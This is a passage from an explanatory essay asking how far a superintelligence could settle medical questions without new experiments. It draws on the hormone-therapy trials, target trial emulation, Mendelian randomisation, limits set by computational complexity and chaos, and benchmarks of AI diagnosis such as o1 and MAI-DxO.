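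Very large effects are easier to establish. Doctors never ran a trial that assigned people to smoke for decades, but in 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed what a hidden factor would need to be like to explain the link with lung cancer. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers and smoking is harmless, then whatever causes the difference must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody could think of a plausible candidate. A factor that is twice as common in one group could explain the twofold difference in the table, and such factors are easy to find. Most new drugs have effects smaller than twofold, so a hidden factor could easily explain an apparent benefit.

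### Hormone therapy after menopause

Doctors prescribe hormones to relieve hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause. By the 1990s, many also believed that hormones protected women's hearts. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* recounts that hormone prescriptions in the United States rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly in the hope of such benefits. In 1998, researchers pooled the observational studies, in which women and their doctors had chosen the treatment. Women who took oestrogen with a second hormone, progestin, had about 34% less coronary heart disease than women who took neither.

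The Women's Health Initiative tested this combination in a randomised controlled trial, described in *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002). Researchers at 40 American centres recruited 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 and assigned 8,506 to the hormones and 8,102 to a placebo. They planned to run the trial for 8.5 years but stopped the treatment after an average of 5.2 years, because the increase in breast cancer had passed a limit set in advance and the overall risks exceeded the benefits.

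The researchers reported *hazard ratios*, which compare how fast events occur in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.29 means events occur 29% faster in the treated group. The ratio was 1.29 for coronary heart disease, 1.41 for stroke and 1.26 for breast cancer, but 0.66 for hip fracture. In absolute terms the changes were small. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were seven more cases of coronary heart disease, eight more strokes and five fewer hip fractures. Deaths from all causes hardly differed between the groups.

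With more complete counts, researchers later put the ratio for coronary heart disease at 1.18, with a plausible range of 0.95 to 1.45. The evidence that the hormones harm the heart is therefore weaker than it first appeared. But the whole range is well above 0.66, the ratio from the pooled observational studies, so the trial still contradicts the idea that hormones prevented a third of heart disease in women like these.

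One possible reason for the conflict is that healthier women had chosen to take hormones, as in the table. Another is that, as *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* explains, the observational studies compared periods in which women were taking hormones with periods in which they were not, unlike a trial that starts two groups at the same moment. If hormones cause heart attacks soon after a woman starts taking them, this comparison can miss many of those heart attacks. A woman who has one in the first months may never be counted among the long-term users, who then look healthy because they are the women who got through those months without a heart attack.

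An earlier trial in women who already had heart disease found signs of this pattern. According to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, the hormones made no difference overall (hazard ratio 0.99), but the ratio was 1.52 in the first year and 0.67 in the fourth and fifth. The later figure is less reliable because the women still in the trial by then no longer formed two groups matched by random assignment.

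In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (2008), Hernán, Alonso and colleagues reanalyzed one of the old observational studies, which had followed American nurses, as if it were a sequence of trials. For each trial, they identified the women who could have joined, separated those who then started the hormones from those who did not, and followed both groups from that point. They kept a woman in the group that started hormones even if she later stopped, as researchers usually do in a trial.

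The old data now gave quite different results. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.42 in the first two years and 0.96 over the whole period. It was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the other women. Hernán and colleagues concluded that most of the remaining difference from the trial could be due to time since menopause and length of follow-up.

Yudkowsky could fairly cite this case, because better analysis of the same records that had seemed to show strong protection revealed signs of early harm, without any new patients. A superintelligence might have done this analysis in the 1990s. However, the plausible range for the first two years was 0.92 to 2.20, so the data were compatible with anything from a slight benefit to a doubling of risk. Hernán and his colleagues also published six years after the trial, so they already knew what result a good analysis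 should approach.

Before the trial, a superintelligence could probably have concluded at most that the evidence that hormones protected the heart was much weaker than doctors believed. Even that would have been very useful, because healthy women were taking hormones partly for this benefit, and a doctor who knew it was unproven could have advised many of them differently. The trial was still needed to find out whether the hormones did harm.

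### How often reanalysed records agree with trials

The method Hernán and his colleagues used is now called *target trial emulation*. Researchers write down the trial they would run if they could, including who may join, when follow-up begins and what counts as an outcome. Then they find people in existing records who could have joined it, and adjust for the recorded differences between the treatment groups. This avoids mistakes in counting, such as leaving out early heart attacks, but it does not correct for confounders that nobody recorded.

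The RCT-DUPLICATE project tested the method on a larger scale, using American insurance records to emulate 32 drug trials (Wang and Schneeweiss, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023). The correlation between the emulations' results and the trials' results was 0.82, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. For the 16 trials that the team could imitate most closely, the correlation was 0.93.

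These results are impressive, but the team had chosen trials that seemed feasible to emulate. Heyard and colleagues explain in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* that insurance records had to contain the key facts, such as the main outcome and the criteria for joining the trial. The comparison would therefore have excluded any question that the records cannot address at all.

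Agreement was weaker in a broader review. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers 106 pairs of trials and emulations from 49 studies, some of them from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between trial and emulation results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 emulations that imitated their trials most closely. In 79% of the pairs, the difference between the two results was no larger than chance could explain. That figure somewhat overstates agreement, because when a study is small and imprecise, chance can explain even a large difference. By the usual test of statistical significance, the trial and the emulation led to the same conclusion in only half of the pairs.

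On average, the emulations neither overstated nor understated the drugs' benefits. But a doctor needs to know about one drug at a time, and 17% of the emulations gave a ratio less than 0.70 times or more than 1.43 times the trial's. If a trial finds that a drug cuts deaths by 20%, an emulation with an error that large would show either a cut of more than 44% or an increase of more than 14%.

Wang, Tang and colleagues found worse agreement between emulations and trials where a treatment takes a long time to work. Heyard and colleagues had also found problems with treatments that begin in hospital, which insurance records cover poorly. These clues would help a researcher only a little in deciding which emulations to trust, because the best combination of features in the 2026 review explained only about 10% of the variation in how closely the pairs agreed. A superintelligence might find better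 warning signs, but it would need to compare emulations with trials to learn which signs work.

Hardly any of this evidence comes from predictions made before the trial's result was known. RCT-DUPLICATE set out to predict the results of seven trials that were still running, according to the NIH Collaboratory's *Emulating Randomized Clinical Trials with Non-randomized Real-world Evidence Studies* (2023), but the project's main publication includes only two of them. Wang, Tang and colleagues note that researchers did all the emulations in their review after the trial's result was published. Knowing the result can influence many small choices in an analysis, even if nobody means to cheat, and researchers may not bother to publish an emulation that failed.

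Observational studies published before the matching trials have a worse record. The 2026 review cites an analysis of 16 such studies, which on average made treatments look considerably better at preventing death than the trials later did. Most such studies did not imitate a trial as carefully as a modern emulation does, so their results probably understate what a superintelligence could do with the same records. Nobody has yet run the obvious test, which is to register emulations of several dozen unfinished trials and wait for the trials' results.

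### Genes as natural experiments

Another method, *Mendelian randomisation*, uses random assignment that has already happened. *Innovative design and modelling to improve sex and gender analysis* describes it as a "natural" randomised trial. Each person inherits a random mix of their parents' genetic variants, and some variants act like a weak drug taken from birth. If people who inherit a variant that lowers the level of a protein get less heart disease, the protein may be a cause of heart disease.

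The basic calculation is to divide the variant's effect on the disease by its effect on the protein, which gives the protein's effect on the disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a variant lowers a protein by 5 units and the risk of a disease by 3%. A drug that lowers the protein by 50 units has ten times the variant's effect on it. If each 5-unit reduction lowers the remaining risk by 3%, the drug leaves 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74 of the original risk, so it should prevent about a quarter of cases.

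Genetic data are free of some of the confounding that affects other records, because frailty or wealth in later life cannot change the variants a person was born with. Researchers have therefore settled some questions without a trial. For example, people who sleep badly are more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease, but *UK Biobank*, a review of research on a large British health database, reports that genetic studies refuted the idea that poor sleep causes it. The link may exist because the early stages of the disease disturb sleep.

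The method depends on three assumptions of its own. The variant must affect the protein, which researchers can check by measuring the protein. The variant must not be more common in groups whose risk of the disease differs for other reasons, such as ancestry. And it must affect the disease only through the protein. If it also affects the disease in another way, the result of the division will include both effects.

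Researchers can look for evidence against this last assumption. *Proteogenomic and observational evidence implicate ANGPTL4 as a potential therapeutic target*, a study of how to prevent bowel cancer, checked that the variants changed fats in the blood as expected and that the same variant seemed responsible for both the change in fats and the change in cancer risk. A superintelligence could run far more checks and would know more about what each gene does. But a variant that passed every check could still affect the disease by another route, through something nobody has measured.

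A variant also differs from a drug in timing. *Mendelian Randomisation*, a 2025 review, points out that a variant can act over a whole lifetime, whereas a trial measures a treatment given for a few years. People with a disabled copy of *PCSK9* had 28% less LDL cholesterol and 88% less coronary heart disease. In a large trial, the antibody evolocumab, which blocks the same protein, lowered LDL by about 59% but reduced heart attacks and related events by only 15% over roughly two years. The genetic evidence correctly predicted that the drug would help, but it would have been a poor guide to the size of the benefit.

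In 2026, a heart drug failed in a large trial despite strong genetic support. The drug lowers Lp(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. A person's Lp(a) level depends mostly on a single gene, and several large studies had found that people who inherit variants for high Lp(a) have more heart attacks. This suggested that lowering Lp(a) would prevent heart attacks. Novartis tested the drug, pelacarsen, on more than 8,300 adults with cardiovascular disease in 42 countries. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that Lp(a) fell by an average of 78%, but that the drug did not improve cardiovascular outcomes. Fidler (2026), in *Novartis, Ionis drug failure spurs questions about an emerging class*, called the result a surprise.

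Low Lp(a) may protect people only if they have it for decades, or treatment may come too late once their arteries are damaged. The variants might also raise the risk in some way that the drug does not reverse. The earlier genetic data were consistent with each of these possibilities, and also with the drug working. A superintelligence might have been less confident than Novartis and suggested testing younger people, but it is hard to see how it could have been sure of the result from the genetic data alone.

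Nobody has taken a newly designed molecule, so there are no patient records to reanalyse as a trial. Genetic variants can suggest what will happen if a drug changes its intended target, but the molecule may also act on other proteins or break down into something that damages the liver, and no inherited variant mimics those effects. To predict them without giving the drug to anyone, a superintelligence would have to work out what the molecule does in the body from chemistry and biology.

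## Limits set by computation, chance and chaos

A superintelligence might try to calculate what a new molecule does in the body, starting from the laws of physics. It could fail because the calculation takes too long, because the outcome depends on chance, or because differences too small to measure grow until they change the result. Extra intelligence helps much more with some of these problems than with others, though people often lump them together as "complexity".

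### Problems that grow too fast

Ramez Naam, a novelist and technologist, argued that computation limits any mind, however intelligent. The writer Gwern Branwen quotes him in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Chemists began modelling molecules on computers in the 1950s. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did then, but the modelling is still hard because the work grows much faster than the size of the system being modelled. Naam says that even with the fastest and least accurate methods, the number of steps grows with the square of the problem's size. For other problems the work grows exponentially, including exact models of quantum systems and, he thought, some cases of protein folding.

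The table shows what a trillion times more computing power would buy at different rates of growth.

| Steps needed for a problem of size N | Largest problem that a trillion times more computing power can solve |
|---|---|
| N | A trillion times larger |
| N² | A million times larger |
| N³ | Ten thousand times larger |
| 2ᴺ | Larger by 40 units |

In the last row, each extra unit doubles the work, and 40 doublings use up the trillion. The work in exact quantum calculations grows this way. A human body has vastly more than 300 particles, but a full description of even 300 that can each be in two states takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

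Naam argued that AI systems could not rapidly make themselves more intelligent. The same reasoning suggests that a superintelligence could calculate only a little more about a drug than chemists can.

### Gwern's reply

Gwern reconstructs the argument as a chain of premises:

1. Most problems that an intelligent agent has to solve grow very fast with size.
2. Nobody can solve such problems unless they are small.
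3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than other agents.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

Gwern considers every premise questionable or false. His main objection to the opening premise is that proofs that a problem is hard usually concern finding an exact answer in the worst case. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 60 million billion routes, and no known method is fast on every possible map. But real maps have patterns that a clever program can use. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. In *AI and Intro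 Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow likewise tells students that proving a problem hard in this sense is no longer a reason to give up on it.

An approximate answer is not always good enough, however. A delivery company hardly notices a route that is 0.05% too long, but small errors can matter much more in drug design, because how tightly a molecule binds to its target depends exponentially on the binding energy. At body temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in that energy makes the predicted strength of binding wrong by a factor of ten.

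Gwern also points out that people often replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse owner who wants robots to find their way can put barcodes on the floor. Doctors do something similar when they scan a stroke patient's head. A superintelligence looking for a drug could restrict itself to molecules whose behaviour is easy to predict, as long as some of them worked.

Gwern disputes the third premise. He argues that two agents can face the same rate of growth in a problem's difficulty and still perform very differently, because one has faster hardware or better programs. The table supports him for problems that grow like N² or N³, where more computing power helps a great deal, and supports Naam for exact answers to exponential problems. But a superintelligence would need exact answers only if approximate ones were useless, and it could outperform people by having better methods of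 approximation.

Small advantages can also produce large gains. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak with a leading chess program of 2016. Based on their ratings, the program would be expected to win about 94% of single games and about 99.8% of five-game matches. Medicine has no opponent to beat, so a drug that is 1% better than its rival is worth only about 1% more to a patient. But treatment often involves a series of decisions in which any mistake can do harm. If a patient's care requires 20 correct decisions, a doctor who gets each one right 95% of the time will get them all right in 36% of cases, compared with 82% for a system that gets each one right 99% of the time.

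Gwern's reply refutes the general claim that complexity makes greater intelligence nearly useless, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence could calculate a drug's effects. Programs that solve the travelling salesman problem start with a complete list of the distances between cities, and researchers have no comparably complete data on the human body.

### Protein folding as a test

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. If each of 100 links could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. In 1998, computer scientists proved that even a simplified version of the folding problem is as hard in the worst case as the travelling salesman problem. Participants in early online debates about AI, such as Naam, cited folding as a problem that even a very powerful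 computer might not be able to solve.

Others replied that evolution would have been impossible if real proteins behaved like the worst case. In a secure code, changing one letter scrambles the whole message. If folding worked that way, a small mutation would produce an unrelated shape, and proteins could not have improved gradually. Real proteins therefore had to follow regular patterns, even if nobody had yet found them.

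In a blind test in 2020, the second version of AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of proteins whose structures researchers had measured but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and scientists regard a score of about 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement. AlphaFold had learned which patterns in a protein's chain go with which shapes, partly by comparing versions of the same protein from different species, so it did not have to search through the 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes.

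It could learn these patterns because researchers had spent half a century measuring proteins with X-rays and electron microscopes. They had worked out around 160,000 structures, according to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. They had deposited them in a public database, where each entry precisely described a protein's structure.

Protein folding is still provably hard in the worst case, but this has mattered very little in practice. AlphaFold is therefore a good reason to distrust arguments that a problem is impossible to solve because it is exponentially hard. It is a weaker reason to expect that a superintelligence could solve medical problems by thought alone, because so much of the work behind AlphaFold went into measuring protein structures.

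Records of what drugs do in patients are much less useful for this kind of learning because patients differ, their outcomes are noisy, and companies do not publish everything about drugs that fail. Knowing a protein's shape also does little to show whether a drug that targets it will help patients. The heart drug pelacarsen, for example, lowered Lp(a) as intended but did not help the patients.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

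In October 2026, AI systems disproved a well-known assumption about which problems are hard. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with a list of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The goal is to determine whether any choice of values meets every condition. Checking one choice is easy, but *n* variables allow 2ⁿ choices.

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that, for some fixed number *c* above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least about 2 to the power *cn* steps in the worst case. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the hypothesis, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core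 of the paper's method ten days earlier without human input.

Fortnow explains OpenAI's version in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from smaller factors, the number of steps is 2 raised to a power proportional to

*n* × (log log *n*) ÷ √(log *n*).

The fraction multiplying *n* eventually shrinks towards zero, which the hypothesis had ruled out, but it does so extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of proportionality of one, the fraction for 65,536 variables is 4 ÷ 4 = 1, so the method saves nothing. The fraction falls to a half only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷.

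The actual method helps only on problems even larger than this rough calculation suggests. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out from the paper's own settings that the method tries every possibility whenever there are fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. No computer could store a problem that large. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the method will ever beat the programs people use now for 3-SAT.

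The result also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting a route problem as a 3-SAT puzzle adds too many variables. It does not settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

The discovery matters here mainly as a warning. Gwern had noted that some supposed limits rest on conjectures that experts believe but have not proved, and this famous conjecture turned out to be false. A superintelligence might disprove others, with more useful results. But even a program that solved every 3-SAT puzzle instantly would not supply missing medical facts.

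### Uncertainty from ignorance and from chance

*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty that more knowledge would remove. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the uncertainty due to chance that remains when an observer knows everything available to them. Learning that a coin is fair removes epistemic uncertainty about the coin but leaves aleatoric uncertainty about the next toss.

What counts as chance depends on the observer. A person can't predict a coin toss, but a robot with a high-speed camera might see how the coin leaves the hand and calculate how it will land. The robot needs the camera as well as the ability to calculate, so a superintelligence with only the person's view of the coin would do no better than the person.

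The distinction came up in an online exchange about predicting pinball. One participant argued that the precision of the available information limits how useful intelligence can be, in medicine as in pinball. He gave an example with invented numbers, in which the chance that spinach causes some condition is between 30% and 70%, based on the literature. A superintelligence that combined every document with shopping receipts and medical records might narrow the range to between 56% and 68%, but it would need tools and direct measurements to do better.

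Another participant replied that chance may limit predictions about a particular patient, but that this implies no general limit on what a system can learn. He gave the example of MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that taught itself to play Go. If MuZero watched two professionals play, it would be unable to predict the winner from many positions, but it still learned to play better than any human.

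The first participant answered that Go has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. He added that even an infinitely intelligent player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. A doctor treating a patient whose cancer has already spread widely may be in a similar position.

The reply about MuZero is right on the main point, because choosing well does not require predicting each outcome. Suppose one drug cures 60% of patients, another cures 40%, and chance alone determines which patients recover. Even the best possible forecaster would be wrong 40% of the time about whether a patient on the better drug will recover. But giving that drug to 1,000 patients would still cure about 200 more of them than giving them the other one.

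The comparison with Go fails when it comes to learning which choice is better. MuZero could play millions of games against itself on a computer that applied the rules perfectly. Nobody has a comparable simulator for patients, so a medical system would have to learn the 60% and 40% figures from real people.

It is also hard to know how much of the uncertainty in medicine is due to chance. Suppose doctors give 100 people a drug for one migraine attack and 60 get relief. Each person may have had a 60% chance of relief, or 60 of them may have a trait that makes the drug always work. A superintelligence could not tell which from the first attack alone. If the doctors treat the same people for a second attack, about 36 will get relief both times if the cause was chance, and 60 will if it was the trait. Doctors cannot repeat the treatment when the outcome can happen only once, such as death, though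 they might eventually discover the trait by measuring it directly.

Some uncertainty probably cannot be reduced in practice. Many cancers begin with accidental changes to the DNA of a single cell, and nobody can watch every cell in a living person. When one of two identical twins gets breast cancer, the other usually does not, although they have nearly the same genes. Differences in their lives may explain some of this, and chance much of the rest.

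### How chaos limits prediction

Pinball is also an example of *chaos*, in which small uncertainties about a system grow exponentially over time. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how quickly this happens in a simplified game. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. Because the disks are curved, two balls on slightly different paths bounce off at different angles and move apart on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the gap between them by at least

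2 × 5 cm ÷ 2 cm = 5.

If the player knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the uncertainty grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Quantum physics prevents anyone from predicting much further, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. A superintelligence faces the same limit, even though the game's rules are simple and it knows them perfectly.

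Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply this argument to intelligence in general. Their main real-world example is the weather. They say that detailed simulations predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the place and season.

If errors double every day, the length of a useful forecast in days is

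log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ error at the start).

A forecaster who can accept an error of one degree and starts with an error of a thousandth of a degree can forecast about ten days ahead, because ten daily doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Making the first measurement a thousand times more precise adds about ten days, and making it a million times more precise adds about 20. In the pinball game, where errors grow faster, a thousandfold improvement adds only about four bounces.

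Better reasoning can still help where forecasters use poor equations or ignore useful data. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that longer forecasts often need exponentially more measurements, but points out that people are not necessarily close to the limit of what can be predicted. If doctors can predict a patient's condition two days ahead and chaos would allow ten, a superintelligence could gain up to eight days.

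It is also unclear how much of the body is chaotic. Heninger and Johnson say that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically in some circumstances and not in others, and they leave open whether the brain as a whole does. Many processes in the body reduce disturbances rather than amplify them. A healthy person who gets slightly too hot sweats and cools down, so a small error in measuring body temperature today hardly affects a prediction for tomorrow.

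### Averages and repeated correction

Chaos often leaves averages predictable. July in London will probably be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Heninger and Johnson agree, and they expect that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such regularities. They add that some chaotic systems can settle into several quite different patterns, or change their pattern unpredictably, which may make even the averages hard to forecast.

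A person may also be able to control a process without predicting it far ahead. Gwern cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. It can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration can force it to stand upright. The essay also argues that if unpredictability made planning hopeless, people could not plan either, but they clearly can.

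Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that return it to them, so they mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits what skill can achieve in that part. A reader discussing *You can't predict a game of pinball* replied that control usually consists of avoiding such situations. Another, responding to *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argued that intelligence includes steering events towards intended results, not only predicting them. The disagreement is partly about what counts as being good at pinball, since the players get high scores even though they can't predict where a freely bouncing ball will go.

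Repeated correction works because it leaves errors little time to grow. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is unstable, and any departure from its target doubles every hour. Without correction, a departure of one unit becomes 1,024 units after ten hours. If a nurse measures the pressure every hour and brings it back to within one unit of the target, the departure never exceeds two units. If the nurse comes only every three hours, it can reach eight.

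In intensive care, similarly, doctors and nurses watch a monitor and adjust drugs that raise or lower blood pressure, without needing to predict the patient's blood pressure a week ahead. Many people with type 1 diabetes wear a sensor that measures their blood sugar every few minutes and a pump that adjusts their insulin. The pump has no information about tomorrow's meals, but its adjustments do depend on forecasting blood sugar an hour or two ahead, because insulin takes time to work and too much of it can be fatal. A superintelligence might improve these short forecasts considerably.

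Control can also end chaos. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's electrical signals become so disorganised that it stops pumping. Doctors give the heart an electric shock, which often lets a normal rhythm resume, without trying to predict the signals.

But control requires a timely measurement and a treatment known to change the outcome in the right direction. Much of medicine lacks both. A person who takes a drug at 50 to prevent dementia at 75 has no daily measurement to show that the dose is too low. Doctors can instead adjust treatment using a surrogate, as they do with cholesterol, but a surrogate may be misleading, as Lp(a) was in the pelacarsen trial.

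### Planning far ahead

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman claim that unpredictability causes skill at processing information to bring diminishing returns as plans reach further into the future. For a short forecast, a sophisticated method can be much better than a simple one. As the horizon lengthens, the errors of both grow until neither can beat a rule of thumb such as "expect the usual weather". Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to have a larger advantage as an engineer than as the head of a company.

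Barak and Edelman compare Swedish men's scores on an army test of mental ability. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, compared with 0.85 for the chief executives of large companies and 0.7 for members of parliament. They argue that if intelligence were the key to long-range decisions, companies would choose leaders from the very top of the range. They group medicine with engineering and law, where decisions are medium-term and high mental ability helps more.

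One reader objected that people's planning ability varies very little compared with that of all possible minds. Luck and personality could therefore decide which people become successful leaders, even if a much more capable planner would do far better than any of them. This is a serious weakness in the Swedish evidence, which covers only abilities within the human range. Barak and Edelman's argument from unpredictability doesn't depend on that evidence, but it doesn't establish how far ahead planning remains useful.

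Some medical decisions require predicting much further ahead than others. Choosing an antibiotic affects the next few days, and doctors can soon see whether it is working. The success of a plan for a country's health system in 2050 depends on elections, wars and what millions of people choose to eat. If Barak and Edelman are right, a superintelligence would improve the choice of antibiotic more than the plan for 2050.

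### Which limit matters most in medicine

Chance and chaos mainly limit predictions about individuals. They may prevent any doctor, however intelligent, from telling a particular woman whether her cancer will return. They interfere much less with finding out whether a treatment works, because that depends on averages. In a trial of 8,300 people, such as the one that tested pelacarsen, chance would rarely shift the share who have a heart attack by more than about one percentage point. Chance therefore does not explain why the experts failed to predict the result.

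They failed to foresee it because they did not know how human arteries respond when Lp(a) falls in middle age. In principle, a superintelligence with unlimited computing power and a detailed enough description of the patients might have calculated the answer from physics, but the exact calculation is far out of reach and nobody has such a description. A real superintelligence would have to use approximations, and it could trust them only after checking them against measurements of real arteries.

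Limits on computation affect medicine mostly by making measurements necessary. AlphaFold could avoid an impossible calculation because researchers had already measured the structures of so many proteins. Most of the corresponding measurements for the effects of new drugs over several years do not yet exist, and a superintelligence would have to get them from experiments.

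## How AI has done so far at diagnosis, prognosis and forecasting

In 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Reasoning alone was enough to settle them, because a computer can check every step of a proof without an experiment.

Doctors learn whether a diagnosis was right only from a later test or from what happens to the patient, and sometimes they never learn. Researchers have tested medical AI on tidy written cases with agreed answers, on real hospital records, and in working clinics where they could see whether patients got better. AI's lead over doctors has been clearest on the written cases.

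### Diagnosis from a written description

In most studies, doctors and a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, read the same description of a patient. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's 2024 o1 models with hundreds of doctors in six experiments.

The hardest cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes puzzling cases for experts to discuss. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78% of 143 cases and ranked it first in 52%. Some of the cases might have been in its training data, but it did almost as well on those published after that data ended (74%) as on earlier ones (80%). It also chose the next test for 136 of the patients, and two doctors judged 87.5% of those choices exactly right.

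The model's largest lead over doctors was in deciding what to do next for a patient. On five cases with scoring rules that 25 experts had agreed on, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using their usual resources. On six diagnostic cases it scored 97% and the doctors 74%, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. The model was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diseases that a doctor must not overlook.

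A written case is easier than a real patient because someone has already decided which facts to include. Brodeur and colleagues therefore also used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department, taking what each record contained at three different times. The o1 model and two experienced doctors each listed possible diagnoses, and two other doctors graded the lists without knowing which came from the AI. The table shows how often each list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

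| Information available | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After an emergency doctor had seen the patient | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The AI's lead over the better doctor was about 12 percentage points on arrival but three on admission. The Sherlock Holmes example seems to suggest the opposite, that better reasoning helps little when there are few clues. Perhaps the first few facts favoured some diagnoses and the doctors did not make full use of them. By admission, test results may have made many of the diagnoses obvious.

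But both doctors did better with the information available at admission than o1 did with the information available on arrival. The facts gathered in between raised the first doctor's score by 24 points, twice o1's lead over that doctor on arrival. They raised the second doctor's score by 20 points, compared with an o1 lead of 17.

These percentages come from few patients. The 12-point lead on arrival is a difference of nine patients, and the three-point lead on admission is a difference of two. The doctors in the study also worked only from text, whereas a doctor in the department can see how ill someone looks. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors often need to decide how urgently to treat a patient and where to send them more than they need to name the disease.

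*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight comparisons from 2024 to 2026, including this one, and the AI scored higher than unaided doctors in all of them. Most used written cases or actors playing patients. In three of the eight, some doctors could consult the AI. This raised their scores by two to seven points, but the AI alone still scored higher. The gap was widest in a 2024 trial in which doctors scored 74% alone and 76% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors may not recognise when they should defer to an AI that reasons better than they do.

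### Paying for each test

Doctors seldom start with all the relevant facts. They have to ask questions and order tests, each of which takes time or money and may rule out some possible diagnoses. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this skill, built at Microsoft and called the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench).

Researchers turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a kind of game. The player first reads two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding near her tonsils who has not improved on antibiotics. The player can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only if the player asks for it specifically. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published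 one. Each visit costs $300, and test prices come from an American health system's list.

Microsoft's own player, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), makes one language model act as five doctors with different jobs:

- The first keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and revises their probabilities after each finding.
- The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diseases.
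- The third looks for evidence against the favourite.
- The fourth objects to expensive tests when a cheaper one would do.
- The fifth checks the others' work for mistakes.

They debate until they agree on the next step. The table compares this system with 21 doctors and with language models given only brief instructions.

| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
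| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The most informative comparison is between o3 alone and MAI-DxO with a budget, because both use the same model and so have the same medical knowledge. MAI-DxO was slightly more accurate and cost about 70% less because it chose its questions more carefully. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 identified antibiotic poisoning as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO used an early question to check whether he had swallowed something in the hospital. He admitted drinking the sanitiser, a blood test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795.

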